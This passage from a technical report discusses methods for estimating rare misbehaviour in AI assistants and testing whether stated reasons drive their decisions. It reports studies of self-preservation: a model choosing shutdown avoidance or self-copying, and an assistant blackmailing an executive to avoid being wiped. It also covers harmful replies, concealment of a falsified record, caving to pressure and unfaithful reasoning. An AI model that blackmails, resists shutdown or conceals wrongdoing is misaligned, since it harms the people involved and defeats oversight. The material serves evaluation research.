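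Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 situations about falsified records and estimates how often the assistant hides the problem in each. The ten riskiest situations have rates of at least 0.1 percent, and the single riskiest has a rate of 1 percent. The values of $-\ln p$ are 6.91 and 4.61, a ratio of 1.5. The forecast assumes the same ratio for each tenfold increase in the number of situations. Dividing 4.61 by 1.5 gives 3.07, or a rate of 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 situations, and dividing again gives 2.05, or 13 percent for the worst of 100,000. If the riskiest situation in the test had instead had a rate of 2 percent, the forecast for 100,000 would be 29 percent. A fit to ten points is steadier than one to two, but Jones and colleagues also found their forecasts sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

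Their main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For efficiency, they mostly scored each request by the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The baseline forecasting method assumed that all the scores, not only the highest, follow a normal distribution.

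| Forecast | Error, tail method | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the worst prompt's true probability 72 percent of the time. If that 72 percent and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the normal curve.

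A second experiment is closer to the valve case. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a choice between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and varied the system prompt that described its job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad action were off by 0.05 on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 0.5. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal curve.

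An evaluator of full traces can't read a decision's probability from a few tokens and has to sample each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did this for 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 or 500 answers to each. Their forecasts for the worst request had an average error of 0.17 and correctly predicted when its probability would exceed 0.5 in 75 percent of cases. But repeated sampling can make the highest observed rates too high. If 1,000 prompts all had a true rate of 1 percent, 100 runs of each would almost certainly produce at least one prompt with an observed rate of 5 percent or more, and the fitted line would predict even worse prompts that don't exist. The evaluator should rerun the highest-scoring prompts and fit the line to the new rates.

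The forecast also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often randomly constructed prompts make a model write far too much or repeat itself. Their estimates varied substantially with how they constructed the prompts, and they describe the results as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as rates for real use. Finally, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer as $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, which treats every query as independent and so has the same weakness as the simpler formula for accumulation when a long session involves related decisions.

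### Sampling rare outputs more often

Direct sampling wastes most of its effort when a behaviour is rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples to measure reliably. Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing from an altered version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, then correcting for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the altered model and $p(x)$ its probability under the original, the estimate from $k$ outputs is

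$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model shows the behaviour in 100 of 500 outputs, and each of those outputs is 2,000 times less likely under the original. Each counts as 0.0005, and the estimate is one in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on five open models and 313 harmful requests. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 samples. Part of that rise could come from errors by the judge model that labelled the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, over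 10,000 samples, flag at least one for 63 percent of requests.

Angell and colleagues had a second model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the target model, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. Even a precise estimate from one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use.

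They then used some of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the rest, and the forecasts were close. They split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups, which makes this an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

Importance sampling can fail without warning if the altered model never produces some form of the behaviour. For example, if the altered assistant hides missing tests only by editing logs, the estimate will leave out cases where the original hides them by deleting emails. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models or in multi-turn conversations. The correction is less stable for long traces because $p/q$ is the product of the ratios for every token, and a few traces with very large ratios can dominate the estimate.

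Liu and colleagues' alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, does not change the model. It starts many outputs at once and pauses them at set points, where it copies the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour and drops some of the ordinary ones. Each output has a weight, and the weights of the copies add up to the probability that their group had before. A poor guess about which outputs are promising makes each single estimate less reliable, but the estimates are still correct on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes other estimators that collapse to zero or overestimate the rarest events, so it is sensible to test any of these methods on a behaviour common enough to count directly.

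### When a divergent trace turns up

In one of the 20 valve traces, the assistant left the record alone because a report would betray a teammate. The evaluator should check that this trace was coded correctly before treating the result as a fact about the assistant. A person should read the whole trace, and a second coder should label it without seeing the first label. These checks matter more for rare behaviours than for common ones. If a coder wrongly flags one ordinary trace in 200 and the behaviour's true rate is 0.1 percent, 1,000 traces will produce about five false flags and only one real case. The log may also show a fault in the run, such as a report left in the outbox by an earlier run, which would make silence reasonable.

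If the trace is real, the evaluator can look for its branching point, the first sentence after which it heads towards a different decision, and rerun the model from just before and just after that sentence. Suppose 1 of 50 continuations from before the sentence ends in silence, and 30 of 50 from after it do. The assistant then seldom takes this path, but usually ends in silence once it has. Each fraction estimates a quantity that Liu and colleagues define for any unfinished output, the probability that it will end in the rare event. The 60 percent is not the overall rate of silence on the valve prompt, because it doesn't account for how rarely the assistant writes such a sentence or for other paths that may lead to silence. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates exploring rare events from estimating how often they occur, and resampling from a branching point is a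 way of exploring them.

To estimate the rate, the evaluator should draw new traces from the original prompt and exclude the 20 that prompted the search. Including them would bias the rate upwards, since the evaluator wouldn't have looked further if they had all ended in a report. Suppose 2 of 300 new traces end in silence, a rate of 0.67 percent. The exact 95 percent interval is 0.08 to 2.4 percent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of two or more silences in 300 traces, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be the same chance of two or fewer. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one silence would be about 49 percent, with a range of 8 to 91 percent. If none of the 300 had ended in silence, the upper limit would be 1 percent, but the rate could not be zero, because the evaluator has already read one such trace.

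## Testing whether the stated reasons affect the decision

In the one valve trace that ended in silence, the assistant gave loyalty to a teammate as its reason. A reason code can't establish that loyalty caused the silence, because the assistant might report just as often when it mentions loyalty as when it doesn't. Variation in the loyalty code would then be unrelated to what the assistant does.

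To learn whether a reason affects the decision, an evaluator has to hold the earlier text fixed and change only what comes after it. Comparing the reporting rates of traces with and without the reason isn't enough, because the decision may have produced the reason. In the hiring task described earlier, Macar and colleagues found that traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99 percent of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the text before it had already determined the answer.

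### Removing a reason from a trace

The method in *Thought Branches* does this by resampling from the middle of a trace:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence of interest.
2. Regenerate the rest many times.
3. Keep the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare their outcomes with those of continuations that begin just after the original sentence.

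If $p_{\text{with}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(a)$ are the shares of continuations that end in outcome $a$, the importance of the sentence is

$$I = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the valve assistant reports in 60 percent of continuations after a sentence about protecting a teammate, and in 90 percent when a different sentence replaces it. The original sentence's importance is 0.23. If the rate without the sentence were 62 percent, its importance would be about 0.001.

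When a reason is removed, the assistant often restates it later in the new continuation. For example, it may skip the sentence about its teammate but write three sentences later that colleagues should stand by each other. The removal would then seem to have no effect, although the reason was still in the trace. To address this, Macar and colleagues search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace there and regenerate the rest. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never returns.

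Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario from earlier research. An AI assistant at a consulting firm reads emails and learns that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its role.

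Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which for a decision split 60 to 40 is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. The simpler measure, which ignores whether the content returns, gave similar values for every category.

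The finding about self-preservation is stronger than the one about plans. The labelling rules put any plan that stressed survival under self-preservation, and if this affected that category's importance, it should have raised it. The result for plans is harder to interpret because a continuation that ends in blackmail will almost always contain a plan for it. Selecting continuations without such a plan therefore mostly picks those that did not end in blackmail, which can make plans seem more influential than they are.

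Removing a sentence from the reasoning also leaves the prompt unchanged. The emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt for every continuation, so the experiment tested whether *writing about* survival affected the outcome, not whether the threat of shutdown did. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it does not rule out self-preservation inside the model. In the valve case, an evaluator could test the effect of the fact itself by editing the prompt so that the technician works for another company.

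Small values of $I$ can arise by chance, so they need a baseline. Two samples of 100 continuations from the same evenly split yes-or-no decision will differ by about 0.01 on average. An evaluator can estimate this noise by comparing two batches of continuations from the same cut.

### Adding a reason instead

A simpler test is to paste a sentence into a trace and see what follows, but the result depends on where the sentence came from. Macar and colleagues inserted doubts, ethical concerns and similar hesitations into the blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when the model itself generated the sentence from the preceding text and the researchers selected continuations with the meaning they wanted. For some of these meanings, blackmail stopped entirely. A pasted sentence can clash with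 the text around it, and the model may continue as though it were absent. An evaluator who pastes in a ready-made remark about loyalty could therefore wrongly conclude that loyalty has no effect on the decision.

This pattern did not hold everywhere. In the blackmail traces, 24.5 percent of handwritten sentences left the next few lines unchanged, compared with 11.4 percent of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, the figures were 9.2 percent for handwritten sentences and 32.3 percent for resampled ones.

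The measured effect of a stated reason also depends on when the evaluator reads the answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserted a false correction into 90 partial solutions from a small reasoning model, each at a point where the model already had the right answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, only 32.2 percent of answers were right. When they let the model continue, 93.6 percent were right, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. The model nearly always recovered from the false correction, so the forced answers alone would overstate its effect on the final answer.

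Forced answers also depend heavily on the last line of a trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), two Qwen3 models answered questions about several documents almost as well from the final line of their trace as from the whole trace. Removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect in the other kind of test because the evaluator regenerates the trace from that point, and the model usually writes the same conclusion again. When an answer is forced, the model has to answer without the deleted conclusion. Conclusions should therefore not count as reasons in either kind of test.

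### Reasons with small effects

In the hiring task, many sentences each had a small influence on the decision. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and measured how much the rate of "yes" changed after a sentence from each cluster. This method spreads the resampling over many traces, which suits an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a reason code rather than of one particular sentence.

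They report that clusters had reliable effects across traces. Some version of "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" on all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps by emphasizing that an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

Macar and colleagues describe remarks about overqualification as among the strongest reasons for a "no", but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the rate of "yes" by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four of the résumés. "Okay, let's see", which gives no reason, changed that rate by −1.6 to +2.0 points. Effects of one or two points may therefore be noise, or may depend on where the sentence tends to occur in a trace.

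A cause can also influence a whole reasoning trace without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

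The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, appeared 30 percent less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases which fact comes up or whether the model rechecks a step, and these biases add up. Testing one sentence at a time would miss most of this influence. An evaluator who suspects an unstated cause should vary it in the prompt and compare whole traces.

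### When the answer becomes fixed

Instead of testing one reason, an evaluator can ask how much of the trace was still capable of changing the decision. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the stability of a partial trace as the share of continuations that reach the same final answer as the original trace. If the original ended in answer $y$, and $N$ continuations from point $t$ end in $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the stability is

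$$S_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_n = y]$$

In the branching example from the previous section, the stability of the silent trace rose from 2 to 60 percent at a single sentence. Reasons that appear after stability reaches 100 percent do not affect the decision, however much they vary.

High stability does not show that an answer is right. Bachmann and colleagues plotted stability for two small Qwen models on competition mathematics and found similar curves for right and wrong answers. In some traces, nearly every continuation from an early point onward reached the same wrong answer. They show only a few examples, so it is unclear how often this happens. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that wrong answers rarely had very high stability on two sets of mathematics problems, but its stability score also includes the model's confidence at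 successive steps. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers.

The average rise in stability follows partly from selecting traces by their final answer. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among traces that end in the correct answer, the average share of continuations reaching that answer can't fall as the evaluator keeps more of the trace. The same proof works for any other answer. For the hinted questions, Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so copying more of such a trace would raise the share for that answer even if the hint had done nothing. The evidence for the hint's influence is the difference between runs with and without it, while the gradual rise in that share shows how the influence was spread over the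 trace.

In a single trace, the chance of reaching the right answer can rise much less smoothly than it does on average. Across six models, Bachmann and colleagues found that in 36 to 62 percent of correct traces on a 2024 mathematics competition, this chance rose by at least 40 percentage points within one-twentieth of the trace. In some traces, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smaller models, worked through a long calculation and then gave a correct answer unrelated to it. The calculation in these traces did not affect the answer either, even though the answer was still open until the end.

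Measuring a full curve is expensive. With 100 continuations from each of 20 cuts, one 2,000-token trace takes about two million tokens.

### Where the trace comes after the answer

Some traces continue long after the answer is settled, and whether this happens depends strongly on the task. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compared three ways of predicting an answer before a trace ended. The methods were training a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), forcing the model to answer early, and having a second model guess from the text so far. On MMLU questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the second model lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions that take several steps, all three methods began with low accuracy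 and improved together.

Two tests of mathematical reasoning show a similar contrast. Both looked for the first point after which every forced answer was correct. *Settle* (2026) found such a point before the end in 84 to 88 percent of traces on MATH-500, typically a fifth to a third of the way through. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested step-by-step algorithmic calculations and found no such point until the very end in 40 to 84 percent of traces, depending on the model.

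Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the trace by corrupting one step of a correct solution and having the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between arithmetic and the other two sets, but Jia and Mu found that this explained little of the gap. However, the corrupted step may not have caused some of the wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people reviewed a group of cases from that set that an automatic rule had counted as following the corrupted step, and judged that 40 percent had ignored it.

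The valve decision is a choice of action, and the evidence on actions is mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first word of the trace, a probe could predict whether the model would call the tool, with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in the direction associated with calling a tool, or away from it. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, and the new trace often contained reasons for the new decision. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered one concluded in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100.

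The trace may affect the decision even when a probe can predict that decision early. If a request plainly needs a tool, a probe can predict the tool call from the request, even if the model still has to work through it. The alteration also continued while the model wrote the trace, so the trace may have contributed to its effect. With reasoning switched off, the same alteration reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions in nearly every comparison. In a navigation task, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that the written trace controlled the decision that followed.

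A model can also change its reasons to keep its answer the same. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reversed the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that India's Ajay River was not south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often answered no again, this time giving the reason that places on different continents can't be compared. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

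The rate of such contradictory pairs ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards one answer and then justifies it, but acknowledge that the new wording might instead lead it to recall different facts. Either way, resampling only the first question would have shown a stable answer with sound reasons. Where a question can be reversed, adding the reversed version to resampling takes little extra work.

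### What an imperfect trace can still reveal

A trace can be informative even if it is an incomplete account of what produced the decision. Ballon and colleagues gave five open models some or all of their own traces on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no trace. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and a trace from another question changed it by −18 to +3. The content of the trace therefore affected accuracy, whether or not the trace describes the model's internal workings.

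*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which popularized the test of cutting a trace short and forcing an answer, points out that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion may still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning that doesn't change the answer and reasoning that is unfaithful tend to occur on different questions. Reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when the model already strongly favoured one option, and it was unfaithful more often when the model's initial preference was weak.

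A stated reason can help predict a decision even if it has no effect on it. If remarks about loyalty appear only in traces that end in silence, they identify those traces whether or not they caused the silence. The hiring traces almost never cited the candidate's race or gender, but their sentences differed between candidates. In a statistical model, those differences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Comparing many traces could therefore have revealed a bias that no single trace stated.

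The disagreement is therefore partly about what the evaluator wants to know. A symptom is enough to flag suspicious runs under the test conditions. It is less useful for judging whether a decision would change if the reason did, because the symptom and the decision may no longer be linked when conditions change. Reading varied reasons as instability assumes that the reasons affect the decision, which requires testing whether changing the reasons changes the decision.

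### Weighting each reason by its effect

The practical rule is to measure the effect of each reason code before treating its variation as instability. Let $q_r$ be the share of traces that cite reason $r$, and $e_r$ the change in the probability of the main conclusion when resampling keeps that reason out. Two traces differ on whether they cite $r$ with probability $2q_r(1-q_r)$. A simple effect-weighted dispersion is then

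$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_r 2q_r(1-q_r)\,|e_r|$$

This formula is an illustration and has no published validation. Suppose an evaluator obtains the following results for the valve prompt:

| Reason | Traces citing it | Chance that two traces differ | Change in reporting rate without it | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may be injured | 90% | 0.18 | −30 points | 0.054 |
| Company rules require a report | 50% | 0.50 | −2 points | 0.010 |
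| The assistant may share the blame | 40% | 0.48 | −1 point | 0.005 |
| There may be an innocent explanation | 20% | 0.32 | +40 points | 0.128 |
| A report would betray a teammate | 30% | 0.42 | 0 points | 0 |

Rules, blame and loyalty account for 74 percent of the unweighted variation but only about 8 percent of the weighted total of 0.197. Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from the innocent explanation (that the technician may have made an honest mistake), which only a fifth of the traces mention. An evaluator who looked only at how often the reasons varied would worry about rules, although the decision is most sensitive to whether the assistant considers the innocent explanation.

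Noise can give some weight to a reason that has no effect on the decision, because the formula uses the absolute value of the effect. At a reporting rate of 80 percent, with 100 continuations on each side, such a reason would still show a change of about 4.5 percentage points on average. The evaluator should average each reason's signed effects over several traces before taking the absolute value, and report an interval for each reason.

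The formula can also miss the influence of reasons that are each enough to produce the decision. If either the danger or the company rules would make the assistant report, removing only one won't change the decision, so neither seems to have an effect. Removing both would reveal their influence. Likewise, if nearly every continuation ends in a report, no single reason can show much effect, even though the reasons together may keep the decision stable. Low-weight codes should stay in the record as possible symptoms, particularly rare ones that appear alongside a dangerous action.

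## Checking the measure against later behaviour

Weighting each reason by its effect shows which reasons influence the valve assistant's decision in short runs from a blank start. An evaluator can also test whether varied reasons in these runs predict contradictory decisions in long sessions. To do this, the evaluator measures the variation in many situations, then checks whether the model's decisions later changed more often in the situations with high variation.

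### Designing a fair test

The dispersion score and the later behaviour have to come from separate runs, because measures taken from the same runs can be correlated by arithmetic alone. For instance, if the most common answer appears in four of ten runs, accuracy across those runs can't be above 40 percent, so low agreement guarantees low accuracy. The evaluator should also finish coding the reasons before anyone reads the long sessions, so that nobody adjusts the codes to fit the outcome.

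A study should define the later outcome in advance, because "inconsistent" can mean several things. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They challenged every right answer eight times in a row, with objections such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. Claude 4.5 switched to a wrong answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had got right, but later returned to the right answer on at least 175 of those. A count of all changes would include these cases, while a comparison of the first answer with the last would miss most of them.

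Some changes of decision are justified. If the technician sends a dated printout of the pressure test at turn 30, the assistant should change its decision. The evaluator should therefore script the session so that it adds no information relevant to the decision, or ask people to judge which changes the new information justified.

A short calculation separates drift from the dispersion that can be mistaken for it. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the assistant reports the false record at the start of a session, and $p_t$ the probability at a later checkpoint. Two replies from the same point differ with probability $D = 2p(1-p)$. One reply from the start and one from the checkpoint differ with probability

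$$p_0(1-p_t) + p_t(1-p_0) = \frac{D_0 + D_t}{2} + (p_0 - p_t)^2$$

The fraction on the right-hand side is due to dispersion, and the squared difference is due to drift. If the assistant reports in 80 percent of runs throughout, the two replies differ 32 percent of the time, even though the reporting rate hasn't changed. They also differ 32 percent of the time if the rate falls from 100 to 68 percent.

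A test that compares single replies would therefore be circular, because $D_0$ is part of the formula and situations with high dispersion would automatically show more changes later. To avoid this, the evaluator can save a copy of the session at each checkpoint, ask for the decision many times from that copy, and compare the rates between checkpoints. These replies should not go back into the session, because they could influence what follows. With 20 replies at each checkpoint and a rate near 80 percent, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so detecting a small drift takes more replies.

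The usual summary of how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen situation that later became inconsistent has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. If $n_1$ situations became inconsistent and $n_0$ did not, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

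where $i$ runs over the inconsistent situations, $j$ over the others, and $s$ is the dispersion score. Suppose three situations with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 later became inconsistent, and four with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 did not. The inconsistent situation has the higher score in 8 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, but values in between are less useful than they may sound. If 20 percent of all situations become inconsistent, and the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.62 about 30 percent of the highest-scoring fifth of situations will become inconsistent. With an AUROC of 0.75, about 45 percent will.

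A good AUROC for variation in reasons could still have another explanation. Difficult situations may produce both varied reasons and later changes. Variation in conclusions, which brings variation in reasons with it, may also be doing all the work. If reasons matter in their own right, they must improve a forecast that already includes both of these:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_i = 1)}{P(Y_i = 0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i + \beta_2 H_i(C) + \beta_3 H_i(R \mid C)$$

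Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the model later becomes inconsistent on situation $i$, $d_i$ is the situation's difficulty, and the other two terms are the entropy of the conclusions and the entropy of the reasons conditional on the conclusion. The claim about reasons depends entirely on $\beta_3$. The valve case has no answer key, so its difficulty could be measured as the share of people, or of other models, who disagree with the majority about what to do.

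The evaluator should estimate these coefficients on some situations and report the AUROC on others, once with the reason term and once without it. All paraphrases of a situation have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, some test cases will be nearly identical to cases used to estimate the coefficients, which will inflate the AUROC.

### Errors on the same task

Published studies have tested easier versions of the claim. The easiest is that variation signals errors on the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents could search for document titles, retrieve a document or finish with an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, they took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

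| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, at least 4 sequences | Best AUROC for wrong answers | Gain from voting | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 | 0.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 | 0.7 points | 6.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 | 2.0 points | 13.6 points |

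Voting here means taking the most common answer from three runs. Abstaining means answering only when all three agree, and the agents then answered 54 to 65 percent of the questions. According to Mehta, voting helps so little because an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong course, and the runs then make the same mistake. For Claude, 61 percent of errors fell on questions where its runs were consistent, compared with 25 percent for Llama, so a warning based on variation would miss most of Claude's errors.

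The AUROC column shows whichever measure worked best for each model, either the number of action sequences or the entropy of the answers. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic. Even so, variation was a better predictor than the models' own confidence ratings, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for three models on the same 100 questions.

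Difficulty explains much of the gap in accuracy. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. When Mehta controlled for difficulty on a continuous scale, the correlation between variation and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. This control is probably a little too strict, because a quarter of each difficulty estimate comes from the tested model's own accuracy, the outcome that variation is meant to predict. Averaging only the other three models' accuracy would avoid this.

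Gemini's results are tentative evidence that variation in how a model works can help predict whether its answer is right, beyond what variation in its answers can. When three Gemini runs gave the same answer, that answer was right 73.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the 72.2 percent for a single run. On questions where ten runs used at most two different action sequences, Gemini was right 86.5 percent of the time. Each filter kept a little over 60 percent of the questions. The comparison is rough because the filters used different numbers of runs, and the action sequences recorded searches rather than stated reasons.

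The tool-calling study in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* separates variation in which tools an agent calls, and in what order, from variation in the arguments it passes to them, such as a date or a search phrase. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or valuing an inventory. When nearly all the runs called the same tools in the same order, 90.2 percent were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when the choice or order of tools varied more. The correlation between variation in the arguments and correctness was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant.

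The result for tool sequences comes partly from how runs were scored. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every tool the task required, so a run that skipped a required tool both increased the variation and counted as an error. The contrast with arguments is also uncertain. The reported significance levels imply about 75 combinations of task and model. With that many, the correlation of 0.12 for arguments has a 95 percent interval from about −0.11 to 0.34, which includes the study's correlation of 0.32 for tool sequences.

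The distinction is still useful when sorting stated reasons into categories. Two agents that search for "Alice" and "alice" use different search arguments but do the same thing. Similarly, putting paraphrases of the same reason into separate categories would add the kind of variation least likely to predict later behaviour.

### Reversals under challenge

A harder version of the claim is that the measure predicts a later event, such as a model reversing its answer after an objection. Three studies besides Li and colleagues' eight-round test have looked for warning signs of such a reversal.

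*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, read six lines asserting one wrong option, and answered again. They abandoned 66.5 percent of their right answers when no source was given for the lines, compared with 10.3 percent when the prompt only asked them to double-check.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) challenged seven models with short arguments for wrong answers to MMLU questions. Reversal rates ranged from 17.5 to 97.3 percent. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judge which of two chatbot replies was better, then disputed their verdicts.

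| Study | Predictor | Reversals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Qu | Probability of the model's first answer | Not grouped | Median 0.62, from below 0.5 to about 0.9 |
| Dutta and Moharir | Disagreement between the two judges | 75% after disagreement, 43% after agreement | About 0.59 |
| Li and colleagues | Probability of the final answer sentence | 9.3% in the least confident third, 6.2% in the most confident | About 0.55 |
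| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Hedging and length of the first answer | More hedging and longer answers before reversals | Not reported |

The values of 0.59 and 0.55 were calculated from the published reversal rates, treating all cases in the same group as ties. None of the four predictors measures variation in reasons.

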